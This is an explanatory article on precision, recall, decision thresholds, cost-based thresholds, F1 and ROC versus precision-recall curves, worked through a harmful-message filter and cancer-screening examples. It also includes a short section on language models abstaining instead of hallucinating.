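# Precision, recall and decision thresholds in classifiers and generative models

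## Two kinds of error and the threshold between them

A binary classifier is a procedure that sorts items into two groups, such as spam and legitimate mail, or tumours and healthy tissue. Most classifiers give each item a score that tends to be higher for the items someone wants to find, and a separate rule turns that score into an action. The rule is usually a decision threshold, and the system acts only on items that score above it. The scores of the two groups nearly always overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms but fewer misses, and whoever sets it decides how many of each to accept. A similar tradeoff arises when a model that generates text can either answer a question or respond that it doesn't know.

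### From a score to a decision

Engineers building a filter for harmful messages on a chat service start with messages that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Training adjusts the filter's internal numbers, called weights, until the harmful examples tend to score higher than the harmless ones. In a very simple filter, each word has a weight and a message's score is the sum of those weights. A neural network has many layers of weights but still produces one score per message. Training doesn't determine the score at which the filter should act. Engineers choose that threshold separately and can change it without retraining the filter.

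The overlap has ordinary causes. A nurse who asks about a lethal dose uses much the same words as a poisoner, and a threat can be perfectly polite. So some harmless messages score high, some harmful ones score low, and four outcomes are possible:

| | The filter flags the message | The filter does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful message** | hit (true positive) | miss (false negative) |
| **Harmless message** | false alarm (false positive) | correct rejection (true negative) |

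The usual measures are ratios of these four counts. Recall is the share of real cases that the system flags, or hits divided by hits plus misses. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real cases, or hits divided by hits plus false alarms. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the system flags. Prevalence is the share of all items that are real cases, and accuracy is the share of all items that the system gets right, counting both hits and correct rejections. In medicine, recall is called sensitivity, precision is called positive predictive value, and doctors quote specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.

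Readers new to the subject often confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of flags that are false. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of harmless items, while the share of flags that are false is the same number divided by the number of flags. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 2% can easily be wrong in four flags out of five, as the following numbers show.

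### A filter for 100,000 messages

Suppose the filter reads 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 for harmless messages and 2 for harmful ones. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, so about 68% of each group's scores lie within one point of its mean. Real scores rarely follow such a neat pattern, but assuming they do makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

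Put the threshold at 2. That is the centre of the harmful curve, so half the harmful messages score above it, and the filter catches 500 and misses 500. For the harmless messages, 2 lies two standard deviations above the mean, and about 2.3% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. This sounds like very little. But there are 99,000 harmless messages, and 2.3% of them is about 2,250. The filter raises some 2,750 flags in all, 500 of them deserved, which gives a precision of 18%. The same calculation for two other thresholds, and for a filter that never flags anything, gives this:

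| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 841 | 159 | about 15,700 | 84% | 15.9% | 5% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 500 | 500 | about 2,250 | 50% | 2.3% | 18% | 97.2% |
| 3 | 159 | 841 | 134 | 16% | 0.13% | 54% | 99.0% |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined | 99.0% |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of error rates a system has at the threshold in use. The trade-off between the two errors changes from row to row. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 catches 341 more harmful messages and adds about 2,100 false alarms, roughly six for each extra catch. Lowering it from 2 to 1 also catches 341 more, but adds about 39 false alarms for each. Whether 39 is too many depends on how much harm a missed message does and how much a wrong flag does, which the score distributions don't measure.

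Accuracy is a poor measure for comparing thresholds. A filter that flags nothing is useless, yet it is 99% accurate because it is right about all 99,000 harmless messages. It is much more accurate than a filter with a threshold of 1 or 2. A threshold of 3 classifies only 25 more messages correctly out of 100,000, since it adds 159 hits and 134 false alarms. Accuracy gives every message the same weight, so when 99 in 100 are harmless, it mostly reflects how well the filter classifies harmless messages.

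*The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) discusses an 1884 article in which J. P. Finley reported success rates above 95% for experimental tornado forecasts in the central and eastern United States. Finley measured success as the percentage of correct forecasts, counting "tornado" and "no tornado" alike. Because tornadoes are rare, a forecaster who always predicted "no tornado" would also have scored a very high percentage.

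### Precision depends on prevalence

Recall looks only at harmful messages and the false-alarm rate only at harmless ones, so neither changes when the mixture of the two changes. Precision does, because its denominator draws on both groups:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

If 10% of the messages are harmful (10,000 out of 100,000), the same filter with the same threshold of 2 catches 5,000 of them. It also raises about 2,050 false alarms on the 90,000 harmless messages. Precision rises from 18% to 71% because a larger share of the messages is harmful.

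Test collections often contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, because real cases are scarce and testers want plenty of them. On such a collection, the same filter at the same threshold has a precision of 96%. A buyer who expects that precision on traffic with 1% harmful messages will find that more than four flags in five are wrong, even if the test measured recall and the false-alarm rate correctly.

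Medical screening has the same problem. A test for bowel cancer might detect two thirds of cancers and wrongly flag 9% of healthy people. If 2,030 people take it and 30 of them have the disease, it will find 20 of the 30 but also flag 180 healthy people, so nine in ten people who test positive don't have cancer. A negative result is much more likely to be correct, since only 10 of the 1,830 people who get one have cancer.

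The formula assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay constant as prevalence changes. This holds if the extra harmful messages resemble the old ones. If the rise comes from a new kind of abuse, the filter may score it quite differently, so recall has to be measured again.

### Scores as probabilities

The 18% in the precision column is an average over every message above the threshold, including those with scores of 3 or 4 that are much more likely to be harmful, so it is not the probability that a message scoring 2 is harmful. The filter's score is not a probability either.

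The probability that a message scoring exactly 2 is harmful depends on the heights of the two bell curves at that score and on how common each kind of message is. The ratio of the harmful curve's height to the harmless curve's is *e* to the power 2*s* − 2, where *s* is the score and *e* is about 2.718. At a score of 2 the ratio is 7.4, so a harmful message is 7.4 times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. But there are 99 harmless messages for every harmful one, so the odds that the message is harmful are 7.4 to 99, a probability of about 7%. The probability is about 36% at a score of 3 and reaches one half only at about 3.3.

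If the filter reported these probabilities instead of its raw scores, it would be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities would match observed frequencies. Of the items given 70%, for example, about 70% would be real cases. Calibration gives a threshold such as "act above 30%" a meaning that people can discuss, but it does not measure how well the filter tells the groups apart. A filter that assigned every message a probability of 1% would be calibrated on this traffic but useless, because it would treat a death threat and a birthday greeting the same. Conversely, doubling every raw score would change the scores but not the ranking of the messages, so the same operating points would be available.

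Calibration also depends on prevalence. If harmful messages become 10% of the traffic, the odds that a message with a score of 2 is harmful are 7.4 to 9, a probability of about 45%. A filter that still reported 7% for such a message would be badly miscalibrated, even though it ranked messages as well as before.

### Moving the threshold and improving the classifier

For a fixed classifier, changing the threshold can only trade one error for the other. Raising it never adds false alarms or removes misses, and lowering it never removes false alarms or adds misses. Reducing both errors requires separating the two groups of scores further, through better training data, a larger model, or more context for each message.

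Suppose that retraining moves the mean of the harmful scores from 2 to 3 and changes nothing else. With a threshold of 2.5, the new filter catches 691 harmful messages and raises about 615 false alarms. The old filter at a threshold of 2 caught 500 and raised about 2,250, so misses and false alarms have both fallen. If the engineers instead leave the threshold at 2, false alarms stay at about 2,250 and recall rises from 50% to 84%.

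A change of threshold is easy to mistake for a change of filter. On a collection that is half harmful, the original filter is 84% accurate with a threshold of 1 and 74% accurate with a threshold of 0. Someone who thought these results came from two competing products would conclude that one was clearly better.

A measure called *d′* ("d-prime") removes the effect of the threshold. It converts recall and the false-alarm rate into positions on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, and subtracts the second from the first. The original filter gives 1 − (−1) at a threshold of 1, 0 − (−2) at a threshold of 2, and −1 − (−3) at a threshold of 3. The result is 2 each time, which is the distance between the means of the two groups. The retrained filter gives 3. The calculation assumes that both groups have bell curves of equal width, which is at best roughly true of real data.

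### Origins in radar and in libraries

The distinction between the ability to tell two things apart and the willingness to say yes comes from signal detection theory. Acoustics Today (2015) traces the theory to work after the Second World War on radar and sonar, whose operators had to pick out weak signals from noise. The Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan studied how people do this, and two Michigan psychology students, David Green and John Swets, brought the theory into psychology. An operator who reports every flicker will miss no aircraft, but this doesn't show that the operator can tell aircraft from noise. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, applies the framework to any judgement based on noisy evidence, from detecting a faint stimulus to deciding whether a defendant is guilty.

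Precision and recall come from information retrieval, the study of how to search large collections of documents. According to *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008), Kent and colleagues proposed the two measures in 1955 as "recall" and "relevance", and researchers later renamed the second one "precision" because the old name caused confusion. The Cranfield tests, which Cyril Cleverdon led at a British aeronautics college in the 1950s and 1960s, produced the first graphs of precision against recall, along with a "law" that one falls as the other rises.

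Cleverdon (1972), in *On the Inverse Relationship of Recall and Precision*, restated the law with four qualifications. It holds within a single system, for searches made in order of expected decreasing precision, with the requirements as the question states them, and on average over a number of searches. The averaging matters because precision can rise when the threshold drops. If three of the four top-scoring messages are harmful, precision is 75%. If lowering the threshold adds a fifth message that is also harmful, precision rises to 80% and recall rises too. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall.

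The early retrieval tests also exposed a practical difficulty with recall. People can measure precision by checking only the flagged items, but to measure recall they also have to find the real cases the system missed, which means judging the rest of the collection or a good sample of it. The recall figure depends on the quality of those judgments, and people disagree about them. The first retrieval test on record, as Saracevic recounts, collapsed because two competing groups could not agree on which documents were relevant.

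### Models that can decline to answer

A generative model, which writes text instead of sorting items, also has an operating point once it can decline to answer. Abstention means declining, for example with "I don't know", and coverage is the share of questions that the model does answer. Answering corresponds to flagging an item, so a wrong answer resembles a false alarm, and an abstention on a question that the model would have got right resembles a miss. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-source model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini abstained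 on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Because the models differ, this comparison doesn't separate caution from ability. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a single model, Qwen3-8B, received extra training that rewarded admitting uncertainty as highly as answering correctly. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, another factual test, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Its accuracy over all questions, abstentions included, fell by less than 15% in relative terms. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), changing the reward for abstaining directly shifted the balance between accuracy and hallucination.

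## Weighing a missed case against a false alarm

Once someone has decided how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, the message filter's threshold follows by arithmetic.

### From two costs to a threshold

Take a message with a calibrated probability *p* of being harmful, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Letting the message through costs, on average, *p* times the cost of a miss. Flagging it costs, on average, (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

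p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general form of this rule. Only the ratio of the costs matters, and Elkan counts wasted time and the severity of an illness as costs, as well as money. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. The filter should then flag some messages that are 95% likely to be harmless. Elkan points out that a bank can likewise sensibly decline a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

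The message filter produces scores, so the 4.8% probability threshold must be converted to a score. The likelihood ratio at a score *s* is the ratio of the two curves' heights, *e* to the power 2*s* − 2. Multiplying it by the overall odds of 1 to 99 gives the odds that a message with that score is harmful. Flagging is the better choice when those odds exceed 1 to 20, the equivalent of 4.8%, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 99/20, or 4.95. Taking logarithms gives 2*s* − 2 > 1.6, so the threshold score is about 1.8.

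| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Total cost, with a miss counted as 20 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | about 15,700 | about 18,900 |
| 1.8 | 421 | about 3,560 | about 11,970 |
| 2 | 500 | about 2,250 | about 12,250 |
| 3 | 841 | 134 | about 16,960 |
| Flag nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 adds about six false alarms per extra catch, which is worthwhile if one missed case is as bad as 20 false alarms. Lowering it from 2 to 1 adds 39 per extra catch, which is too many. The best threshold is 1.8, because the odds that a message just below it is harmful are 1 to 20.

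Engineers don't need to know exactly how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. If the true number is 20 but they guess 10, they will set the threshold at about 2.15, and the total harm from errors will be about 6% above the minimum. If they guess 40, they will set it at about 1.45, and the harm will be about 9% above the minimum.

### Costs that go wrong on paper

Correct decisions often have consequences too. The formula still works if each error's cost is the difference between its outcome and that of the correct decision on the same item, but it is easy to count something twice. Elkan's example is a well-known dataset of German loan applicants, published with a table of costs: 1 for refusing a good customer, 5 for lending to a defaulter and 0 for correct decisions. Elkan objects that a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant was, so refusing a good customer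 should cost the same as refusing a defaulter. The 1 is profit the bank missed, which is measured from a different baseline than the money lost on a bad loan.

In this case the mistake makes the bank's totals wrong but doesn't change its threshold, which is a one-in-six risk of default under either method. If the bank counted the profit of 1 twice, as a cost of refusing and as a gain from lending, the threshold would rise to two in seven. Elkan recommends listing benefits rather than costs and measuring them all from the bank's position before it decides.

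Costs can also differ from item to item. In Elkan's card-payment example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. The bank should refuse a $1,000 payment when the risk of fraud exceeds about 4%, but a $20 payment only when the risk exceeds about 34%.

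The formula assumes that the harm from errors adds up, with the thousandth false alarm as bad as the first. This assumption fails if reviewers start ignoring flags because most of them are wrong.

### When 0.5 is right

A threshold of 0.5 is right when the probabilities are calibrated and both errors are equally harmful. A mailroom that sorts letters between two departments might be such a case, if every mistake means forwarding one letter. The same threshold maximises accuracy, and Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms, which are designed to maximise accuracy, use it implicitly.

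At this threshold, a score of about 3.3, the message filter would catch 97 of the 1,000 harmful messages and raise 48 false alarms. If each miss counts as 20 false alarms, the errors are equivalent to about 18,100 false alarms, not much better than the 20,000 with the filter off.

The number the filter reports also depends on the mix of messages it was trained on. If engineers train it on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, it will report 0.5 for a score of 1, because the two bell curves are equally high there. On live traffic, only one message in 100 with that score is harmful, so a threshold of 0.5 would make sense only if a miss were as bad as 99 false alarms.

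Some engineers use this effect to build error costs into the training data. If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, they can keep one in 20 harmless examples and leave the threshold at 0.5. Elkan argues that such rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. He recommends training on the original data and applying the cost-based threshold to the resulting probabilities.

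### Limits in place of prices

People who can't put a ratio on the two kinds of error can often set a limit on one of them. Neyman-Pearson classification keeps one error rate within a limit and makes the other as small as possible. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) relates it to hypothesis testing, where the Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that the best rule is again a cut-off on the likelihood ratio. With a 1% limit on false alarms, the message filter's threshold is 2.33, at which it catches 372 harmful messages and wrongly flags 990 harmless ones. The limit can also apply to misses. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give cancer diagnosis as a case for limiting the share of patients wrongly declared healthy.

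A threshold that meets a false-alarm ceiling on a sample may not meet it in use. Tong and colleagues ran a simulation with the same two bell curves as the message filter, but with equally common classes. They drew 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items each, and in each they chose the lowest threshold that kept the sample's false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Only about half of those thresholds had a true rate below 5%. They propose a stricter threshold, chosen to keep the chance of exceeding the ceiling small. With 250 harmless messages set aside to choose the threshold, a 5% ceiling and a 5% chance of exceeding it, their formula allows six of the 250 to score above the threshold, compared with 12 under the first method.

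According to *Imbalanced classification* (2020), cost-based thresholds lack this guarantee. But limiting one error rate this way can make the other very large. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) illustrates this with data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. It proposes leaving some cases undecided to keep both error rates low among the rest, though someone still has to deal with the undecided cases.

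Staffing can also limit how many messages the filter flags. If reviewers can read 500 messages out of every 100,000, the filter should send them the 500 with the highest scores. This requires only a ranking, not calibrated probabilities. The threshold is then about 2.77, and the reviewers find 221 harmful messages. The next message in the queue has about a 26% chance of being harmful, far above the 4.8% at which flagging becomes worthwhile if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A company that accepts that ratio therefore has a case for hiring more reviewers.

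When review capacity is fixed, a surge in harmful messages lowers recall. If harmful messages rise from 1% to 10% of traffic, the threshold has to rise to about 3.66 to keep the number of reviews at 500, and recall falls from 22% to about 5%.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Doctors who use a risk model have to choose a threshold for action, and different doctors and patients will choose differently. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to judge models when thresholds vary. They use the threshold probability, which is the probability at which a patient would opt for treatment, to work out how harmful a missed case is relative to a false alarm. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (2019), Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg describe a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer.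 This doctor's threshold probability is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which means the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

The odds then serve as an exchange rate between the two kinds of flag:

net benefit = hits / *n* − (false alarms / *n*) × *p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ)

Here *n* is the number of people or items and *p*ₜ is the threshold probability. For the message filter with *p*ₜ = 1/21, the exchange rate is 1/20. At a score threshold of 1.8 the filter has 579 hits and about 3,560 false alarms, so its net benefit is 0.00579 − 0.00178, or about 0.0040. This is worth as much as catching 401 harmful messages in 100,000 with no false alarms. Flagging everything has a net benefit of −0.0395, and flagging nothing has zero. Ranking thresholds by net benefit gives the same order as ranking by total loss, since each hit avoids 20 units of loss and each false alarm adds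 one.

To draw a decision curve, an analyst repeats the calculation over a range of threshold probabilities, each time flagging everyone whose predicted risk reaches the threshold. The analyst then plots the results alongside the lines for treating everyone and treating no one. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, did this for 740 men who had prostate biopsies, 192 of whom had cancer. Their model did better than biopsying every man once the threshold reached about 10%, and better than biopsying no one up to about 90%. They thought most men's thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%, because a man with a 50% threshold would consider an unnecessary biopsy as bad as a missed cancer. The model was the best choice over that whole range, so nobody had to agree on exactly how much worse a missed cancer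 is than an unnecessary biopsy. When two models' curves cross within the plausible range, the choice between them does depend on that judgment.

### F1 and its hidden price

Many machine-learning papers summarise a classifier with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the number of hits divided by the sum of flags and real cases. Correct rejections don't count towards it, which is an advantage over accuracy when real cases are rare. If 1% of cases are real, a filter that flags nothing has 99% accuracy but an F1 of zero. But choosing the threshold with the highest F1 also implicitly sets how much a miss matters relative to a false alarm.

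Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that with calibrated probabilities the best threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. Flagging one more item with probability *p* of being positive adds 2*p* to the numerator of F1, on average, and 1 to the denominator. F1 rises only if 2*p* is greater than its current value, so flagging should stop where *p* is half of F1.

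The message filter's best F1 is about 0.32, at a score of 2.47. The probability threshold is therefore 0.16, which amounts to treating a miss as 5.2 times as bad as a false alarm. If retraining moves the mean score of harmful messages from 2 to 3, the best F1 rises to about 0.63 and the implied ratio falls to 2.2, even though a threat does its recipient as much harm as before.

Lipton and colleagues show that the threshold that maximises expected F1 is half the highest achievable F1, so it can't exceed 0.5. They also show that if an uninformative classifier gives every item the same probability, flagging everything maximises expected F1, however rare the real cases are. The decision on one item also depends on the others. An item with a probability of 0.1 is flagged if it is the likeliest in its batch, but not if it is in a large batch where all the others have a probability of 0.5, because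 the threshold there is about one third.

F-beta is a version of F1 with an adjustable weight, beta, which favours recall when it is above 1 and precision when it is below 1. By the same argument, the best threshold is F-beta / (1 + beta²). On the message filter, the best threshold for F2 is the one that would be right if a miss were about 12.5 times as bad as a false alarm, although F2 is usually described as treating recall as twice as important as precision.

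Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, show how F1 can mislead a doctor choosing a cancer test. In their example, 20% of patients have cancer. One test finds 60% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, and another finds 99% and wrongly flags 53%. The first test has the higher F1, 60% to 48%. But among 10,000 patients, the second finds 780 more cancers and leads to 3,440 more unnecessary biopsies, or 4.4 for each additional cancer found. A doctor with a threshold probability of 10% would accept up to nine unnecessary biopsies to find one more cancer. At that threshold, the second test has the higher net benefit, 0.151 to 0.111.

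A beta that works at one prevalence can fail at another. For a doctor with a 10% threshold, the score with beta set to 3 ranks Assel and Vickers's four tests correctly at a prevalence of 20%, but picks the wrong one at 12.5%. Few researchers choose beta at all. A PubMed search by Assel and Vickers found 13,531 records for "F1 score" and 88 for "F2 score". *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025) compares 32 measures for medical use on two criteria. The first is whether the correct probabilities give the best expected score, and the second is whether the measure either leaves out misclassification costs or accounts for them properly. F1 was the only measure to fail both.

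### Who pays, and whether every harm has a price

With a biopsy, the same patient faces both errors, so the patient's own preferences can set the threshold. In the 2019 guide by Vickers and his co-authors, someone with school-age children may accept a biopsy at a low risk, while an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures may accept one only at a higher risk. With a chat filter, a miss harms the person who receives a threat, a false alarm harms the nurse whose question about a lethal dose is blocked, and a third party, the company, chooses the ratio. Elkan's bank likewise puts a refused customer's annoyance at $20. If the customer's own figure were $200, using it would raise the threshold for refusing a $1,000 payment from about 4% to about 18%.

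Some people object that harms such as a death or a false accusation can't be priced at all. Even within the literature on decision curves, *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* concedes that the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. The usual reply is that a threshold needs only their ratio, and that anyone who uses a threshold has already accepted one. The message filter's thresholds imply these:

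| How someone chose the threshold | Score threshold | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Implied price of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 5% on false alarms | 1.64 | 639 | 4,950 | 27 |
| Stated cost ratio of 20 | 1.80 | 579 | about 3,560 | 20 |
| Highest F2 | 2.04 | 486 | about 2,070 | 12.5 |
| Ceiling of 1% on false alarms | 2.33 | 372 | 990 | 7 |
| Highest F1 | 2.47 | 319 | about 670 | 5.2 |
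| 500 reviews | 2.77 | 221 | 279 | 2.9 |
| Probability of 0.5 | 3.30 | 97 | 48 | 1 |

The reply is right about the arithmetic, and the arithmetic is useful. A company that would be embarrassed to announce that a death threat is only three times as bad as a mistaken flag can see that its staffing implies just that. But the implied weighting may not be one that anybody holds. If harmful messages became 10% of traffic, a 1% ceiling on false alarms would leave the score threshold at 2.33, but the implied weight of a miss would fall from 7 false alarms to about 0.6, so the filter would let through messages with a 60% chance of being harmful. Someone who had adopted the ceiling as a rough substitute for deciding how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm would now want to change it, while someone who believes that innocent senders have a right not to be flagged more than once in 100 messages would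 keep it and accept the extra misses.

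## Measuring a classifier across all its thresholds

Engineers often have to compare two filters before anyone has decided how bad a miss is or how many reviewers there will be, so they test each filter at every possible threshold and plot the results as a curve.

### Drawing the two curves

Suppose the engineers have ten labelled messages, four of them harmful. They sort the messages by score, then lower the threshold past one message at a time and count hits and false alarms after each step.

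| Score | Label | Hits so far | False alarms so far | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | harmful | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 2.9 | harmful | 2 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 2.3 | harmless | 2 | 1 | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| 2.1 | harmful | 3 | 1 | 75% | 17% | 75% |
| 1.6 | harmless | 3 | 2 | 75% | 33% | 60% |
| 1.2 | harmless | 3 | 3 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | harmful | 4 | 3 | 100% | 50% | 57% |
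| 0.3 | harmless | 4 | 4 | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| −0.2 | harmless | 4 | 5 | 100% | 83% | 44% |
| −0.9 | harmless | 4 | 6 | 100% | 100% | 40% |

A ROC curve ("receiver operating characteristic", from signal detection theory) plots recall against the false-alarm rate. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the filter flags nothing. Each harmful message the filter then flags moves the curve up by a quarter, and each harmless one moves it right by a sixth, until it reaches the top right corner, where the filter flags everything. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. It can rise as well as fall, and here it rises at the fourth message. A filter that scored messages at random would, on average, trace a diagonal on the ROC plot and a flat line on the precision-recall plot at the height of the prevalence (40% here).

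Both curves come from the same counts. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that on a given dataset each point on one curve corresponds to exactly one point on the other, except where recall is zero. The earlier formula for precision converts a ROC point into a precision-recall point. Rearranged, it converts back:

false-alarm rate = recall × (prevalence / (1 − prevalence)) × ((1 − precision) / precision)

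At a threshold of 2, the message filter therefore has the same ROC point whether prevalence is 1%, where its precision is 18%, or 10%, where its precision is 71%.

Davis and Goadrich also proved that if one classifier's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, the same is true of their precision-recall curves. The same ranking is therefore best for both kinds of curve. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves that this is the ranking by likelihood ratio.

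Joining the points takes more care on a precision-recall plot than on a ROC plot. A straight line is correct on a ROC plot because an engineer could reach any point on it by tossing a weighted coin to choose between the thresholds at its ends. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 real cases and 2,000 negatives. One threshold gives 5 hits and 5 false alarms, and the next gives 10 hits and 30 false alarms. Each extra hit adds five false alarms, so 7 hits come with 15 false alarms and a precision of 32%. A straight line between the two precision-recall points would give 40%. In a more extreme example, with only one measured point between the ends of the curve, straight lines give an area under the curve of 0.50 instead of the correct 0.031.

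### What the areas mean

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. The ten messages form 24 pairs of one harmful and one harmless message, and the harmful one scores higher in 20 of them, so the area is 20/24, or 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

People usually estimate the area under the precision-recall curve by average precision, which is the mean of the precision at each real case. For the ten messages, that is the mean of 100%, 100%, 75% and 57%, or 0.83, which matches the earlier 0.83 only by coincidence.

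The message filter has a ROC area of 0.92 because the difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one, which has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, is above zero 92% of the time. Yet at a threshold of 2, only 18% of the filter's flags are correct. Both figures can be true because the ROC area compares one harmful message with one harmless one, while live traffic contains 99,000 harmless messages. On average, 8% of those, about 7,800, score higher than a given harmful message. The precision-recall area at this prevalence is only about 0.27. If 10% of messages were harmful, it would be about two thirds, and the ROC area would still be 0.92.

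Neither area measures calibration, since both depend only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave both areas unchanged, but doctors who followed the reduced probabilities would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

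### The dispute over rare cases

Many researchers believe that the area under the ROC curve makes a classifier look better than it is when positives are rare, and that they should use precision-recall instead. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argued for this with a simulation in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They combined 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives, using the same score distributions each time. The ROC plot looked the same for both datasets. But at one point on the plot, the classifier had 500 true positives in each dataset, with 160 false positives in the first and 1,600 in the second, so precision fell from about 75% to about 25%.

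In a retest of programs that search genomes for microRNA genes, using 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates, RNAmicro had the highest ROC area, 0.886, but a precision-recall area of 0.054. The highest precision-recall area was only 0.106, from MiRFinder, which had a ROC area of 0.772.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues reply in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024) that the ROC plot does not hide a classifier's precision, because anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate it from the plot. In their simulations, the area under the ROC curve stayed constant as positive cases fell from 50% to 1% of the data, while the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. They therefore advise against using precision-recall areas to compare classifiers tested on datasets with different prevalences.

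The ROC area does change if the added negatives are easier than the old ones. Richardson and colleagues show this on data about antibodies, and the ten messages show it too:

| Test set | ROC area | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| The ten messages | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Ten copies of each harmless message | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Ten birthday greetings added, all with very low scores | 0.94 | 0.83 |

A vendor can raise a filter's ROC area by padding the test set with messages that nobody would mistake for threats. Adding more negatives like those already in the set doesn't change the area, so rarity alone doesn't inflate it. Saito and Rehmsmeier are still right that the plot is hard to read when real cases are rare. On a plot ten centimetres wide, the points for all thresholds of 2 and above fall within the first 2.3 millimetres.

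McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, ask which area is better for choosing between models. They write both as averages over the real cases, placing the threshold at each case's score in turn:

ROC area = 1 − average of (false-alarm rate)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false-alarm rate / share of all items flagged)

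Average precision gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking because it divides by the share of items flagged, which is small at a high threshold. Among the ten messages, swapping either the third and fourth or the sixth and seventh would move a harmful message above a harmless one and raise the ROC area to 0.875. The first swap would raise average precision from 0.83 to 0.89, but the second would raise it only to 0.85. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally, and they argue that the choice between the two measures should depend on which mistakes matter in use, not on how rare the real cases are.

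The precision-recall area's extra weight on high scores can also favour one group of people over another. If harmful messages are much more common in one language than in another, most of the highest scores will belong to the first language, and improvements there will raise the precision-recall area the most. McDermott and colleagues prove a limiting version of this for a model calibrated on the group with lower prevalence. In a simulation with prevalences of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly made 15 random shuffles of the scores and kept the best one. Choosing by precision-recall area lowered the ROC area for the group with lower prevalence, while choosing by overall ROC area improved results for both groups.

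Their evidence from real data is weaker. They trained models on four public datasets and looked at sex and race in each. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. The bias grew with the gap in prevalence, but that correlation is based on eight combinations of dataset and attribute, all with much smaller gaps than in the simulation. The result is a good reason for developers to report performance for each group separately, whichever area they use.

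McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is better for rare cases. They found it in 424 papers, and 167 of those cited no source. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich, who recommended the curve for such data but never said that the area under it was the better measure.

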